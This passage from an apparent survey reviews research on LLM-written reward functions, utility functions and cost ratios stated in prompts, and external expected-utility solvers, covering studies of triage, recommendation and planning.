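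Even simple generated code can have consequences that are easy to miss. *LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Step E-Commerce Payment Fraud Risk Detection* (2025) acknowledges that model-written rewards keep a degree of "black-box" behaviour. In one of its examples, the code multiplies the reward by 1.2 at the first step of a payment and by 0.9 at the second, because catching fraud early is worth more. Preventing a $100 loss therefore earns 120 points at the first step and 90 at the second. If the multipliers also apply to penalties, a $100 mistake loses 120 points at the first step and 90 at the second, which favours making mistakes later even though the business requirement didn't call for that.

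*ARM-FM* (2025) gives an unusually open account of what people had to correct. In this system, a language model writes a reward machine, which divides a task into stages and gives rewards for moving between them. Some machines needed no changes, while others had these problems:

| Problem | What a person did |
|---|---|
| No transition for losing progress | Asked the model to add one |
| Too few rewards to learn from | Suggested rewards for steps such as going through doors |
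| Reward values that left the agent stuck in a poor strategy | Rescaled the values and kept the events |

For example, an agent that drops a key should return to the stage of looking for it. A reader who checks only the listed transitions may not notice that this one is missing.

For another 1,000 reward machines, no person intervened, and a language model judged whether they were correct. The judge may overlook the same omissions as the model that wrote the machines. People could check a random sample, but if they found no errors in 100 machines, up to about 3% of the rest could still be faulty, by the same rule as for Friday's meetings. Text2Reward, one of the systems in the survey, lets people without expertise watch the trained policy and say what it does wrong, and a language model then revises the code. This can catch errors that are hard to see in the code, but only if they affect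 the behaviour people watch.

### A utility function in the prompt

A developer can also give a language model a utility function in its instructions. In *UtilityMax Prompting*, Marom (2026) asked three models to recommend romantic comedies that a particular user would like. Some prompts made the request in ordinary words, and others told the model to maximize the product of the film's expected rating, the probability that it is a comedy and the probability that it is a romance. With the formula, the share of suitable films among the top ten rose from 42% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 53% to 58% for GPT-5.4 and from 42% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt with the formula also told the models to list candidates and estimate each part separately, which may have helped by itself, so we can't conclude from these gains that the models maximized the formula.

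To test whether a model follows a stated utility function, researchers ask it for a probability and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. Suppose the prompt says that missing an emergency is r times as bad as sending a patient to hospital unnecessarily. As with the treatment threshold, the model should send patients to hospital when their probability of an emergency is above 1/(1 + r), which is about 9% when r is 10. Researchers can use many such decisions to estimate the ratio the model is acting on, then compare it with the one in the prompt.

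In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated cost ratios from the choices GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout made in four diagnosis tasks. When a prompt stated the costs, the estimated ratios usually moved in the right direction, but many moved too little or too far, and a minority moved the wrong way. The costs the models reported when asked about their priorities matched between 24% and 60% of their decisions, while costs estimated from their choices matched between 61% and 82%.

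Newer models did better in Yamin, Kelly and colleagues' *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026). The researchers used 1,248 versions of emergency cases, seven cost ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and six models at three levels of reasoning each:

| Model | Effect of the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, even with minimal reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and two DeepSeek V4 models, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
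| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction, but too little, especially at the extremes |
| GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models, with minimal or no reasoning | Hardly moved |

When the prompt doesn't state a cost ratio, a model's decisions still imply one. The implied ratio in this study varied with the model and with how much it reasoned. In an earlier test, ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recognised only 48% of emergencies. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it, ranked patients well by risk, and it caught roughly 50% more emergencies when the prompt gave a ratio of 5 or 10. An implied ratio that weighs against referring people may therefore explain much of the product's poor result, although the researchers could not reproduce the product exactly.

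The wording of a utility function can affect behaviour as much as its numbers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, expressed the same trade-off as a probability threshold, as penalties for errors, and as a bet. For example, a threshold of 33% is equivalent to penalising a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm, or to a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models used different thresholds for equivalent prompts, often a higher one for the bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the paper presents, largely avoided these differences and came closest to the stated thresholds.

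### Wrong beliefs and wrong choices

A model that departs from the best decision may have misjudged the probability or misapplied the utilities. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two. The treatment table from the first section shows how. At a true probability of 8%, not treating costs 1.8 more on average than treating, and the threshold is about 6%:

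| Reported probability | Choice | Loss from the belief | Loss from the choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Do not treat | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 8% | Do not treat | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4% | Treat | 1.8 | −1.8 | 0 |

In the last row, the model makes the right choice despite its reported belief, perhaps because it used a different belief when choosing.

On simple problems, GPT-5.5 with a medium amount of reasoning made no errors in its probabilities or its choice of action. When the evidence was harder to interpret, models that had done well on the simple problems lost utility mainly through wrong probabilities. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose the action with the highest expected utility only 87% to 90% of the time, even when the prompt supplied the probability. A short written utility function can therefore largely determine what a strong model that reasons will choose once its belief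 is known, but the belief itself is harder to predict.

These methods work best if the probability a model reports is the one it acts on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops tests of this that don't require the model to be a perfect maximizer. To elicit probabilities, Yamin, Tang and colleagues used a question that had performed well on those tests.

Smaller models often contradict the probabilities they have just given. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models of 2 to 12 billion parameters to keep their original beliefs and choose the action with the highest expected utility. This made the models substantially more consistent, including on subjects and wordings absent from the training data.

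The researchers also tested prompts that leave out part of the utility function. A prompt might state that failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, but omit the cost of unnecessary help. Without both costs there is no threshold, so the model should decline to decide. Models trained to detect missing costs became worse at deciding cases where both costs were given. The researchers therefore used one model to check for missing costs and another to decide, which gave the best overall accuracy for five of the six models.

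### Calculating expected utility outside the model

A developer can instead take the final choice away from the language model. In the triage study, a hospital could use the model only to estimate a probability and have an ordinary program apply the threshold. Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so Yamin, Kelly and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from cases that local doctors have reviewed. If only 9% of the patients to whom a model assigns a 20% probability have an emergency, a hospital with a cost ratio of 10 should set the threshold near 20%, not 9%.

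*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) automates more of the process. A language model lists the uncertain factors, such as next year's weather, and estimates their probabilities. It then ranks combinations of actions and circumstances, and a statistical method turns the rankings into utilities. A program calculates each action's expected utility and picks the action with the highest. On 120 problems about which fruit a farmer should plant, GPT-4 with this method chose correctly in 73%, while o1-preview, a reasoning model, was correct in 33% when asked directly.

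The test is weaker than its 120 problems suggest, because they were all the possible choices among the same seven fruits. Knowing only which fruit would do best is enough to solve 63 of them. The forecasts also contributed little with GPT-4, since replacing them with equal probabilities in a smaller version of the method lowered accuracy only from 60% to 58%. A user can inspect DeLLMa's utilities, but no person wrote them. GPT-4's preferences agreed with those of the human judges, the researchers themselves, 70% of the time.

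*DecisionFlow* (2025) likewise has a language model extract the actions, attributes and constraints from a text before comparing utilities. Such methods suit single decisions better than long plans. *PlanU* (2025) tested DeLLMa with a small model on stacking blocks, where moves could fail. DeLLMa did well on two-step tasks but much worse on longer ones.

For repeated decisions, a language model can supply the transition probabilities of an MDP and leave the rest to a solver. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) tested this in a simulated coding task with 46 states, where the aim was to minimize the expected time per task:

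| Who chose each move | Minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Solver with the true probabilities | 29.94 |
| Solver with the language model's estimates | 29.94 |
| Language model, after reasoning | 32.21 |
| Language model, quick judgment | 32.96 |

The solver lost no performance by using the model's estimates. When the model chose the actions itself, it took only 8% to 10% longer, but its actions differed from the solver's policy in 41% to 46% of the states. As with other flat maxima, the written objective predicts individual moves much less well than one would expect from the small increase in time.

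Once the model has supplied its estimates, a solver chooses every move according to the objective, except when there are ties. But Claude wrote this simulated world, with a list of states designed to contain what the solver needed. In a real coding project, a person or a model would first have to decide which states to include. If none of them records whether a change breaks another team's software, the solver can't account for that damage, even if the written objective penalizes it.
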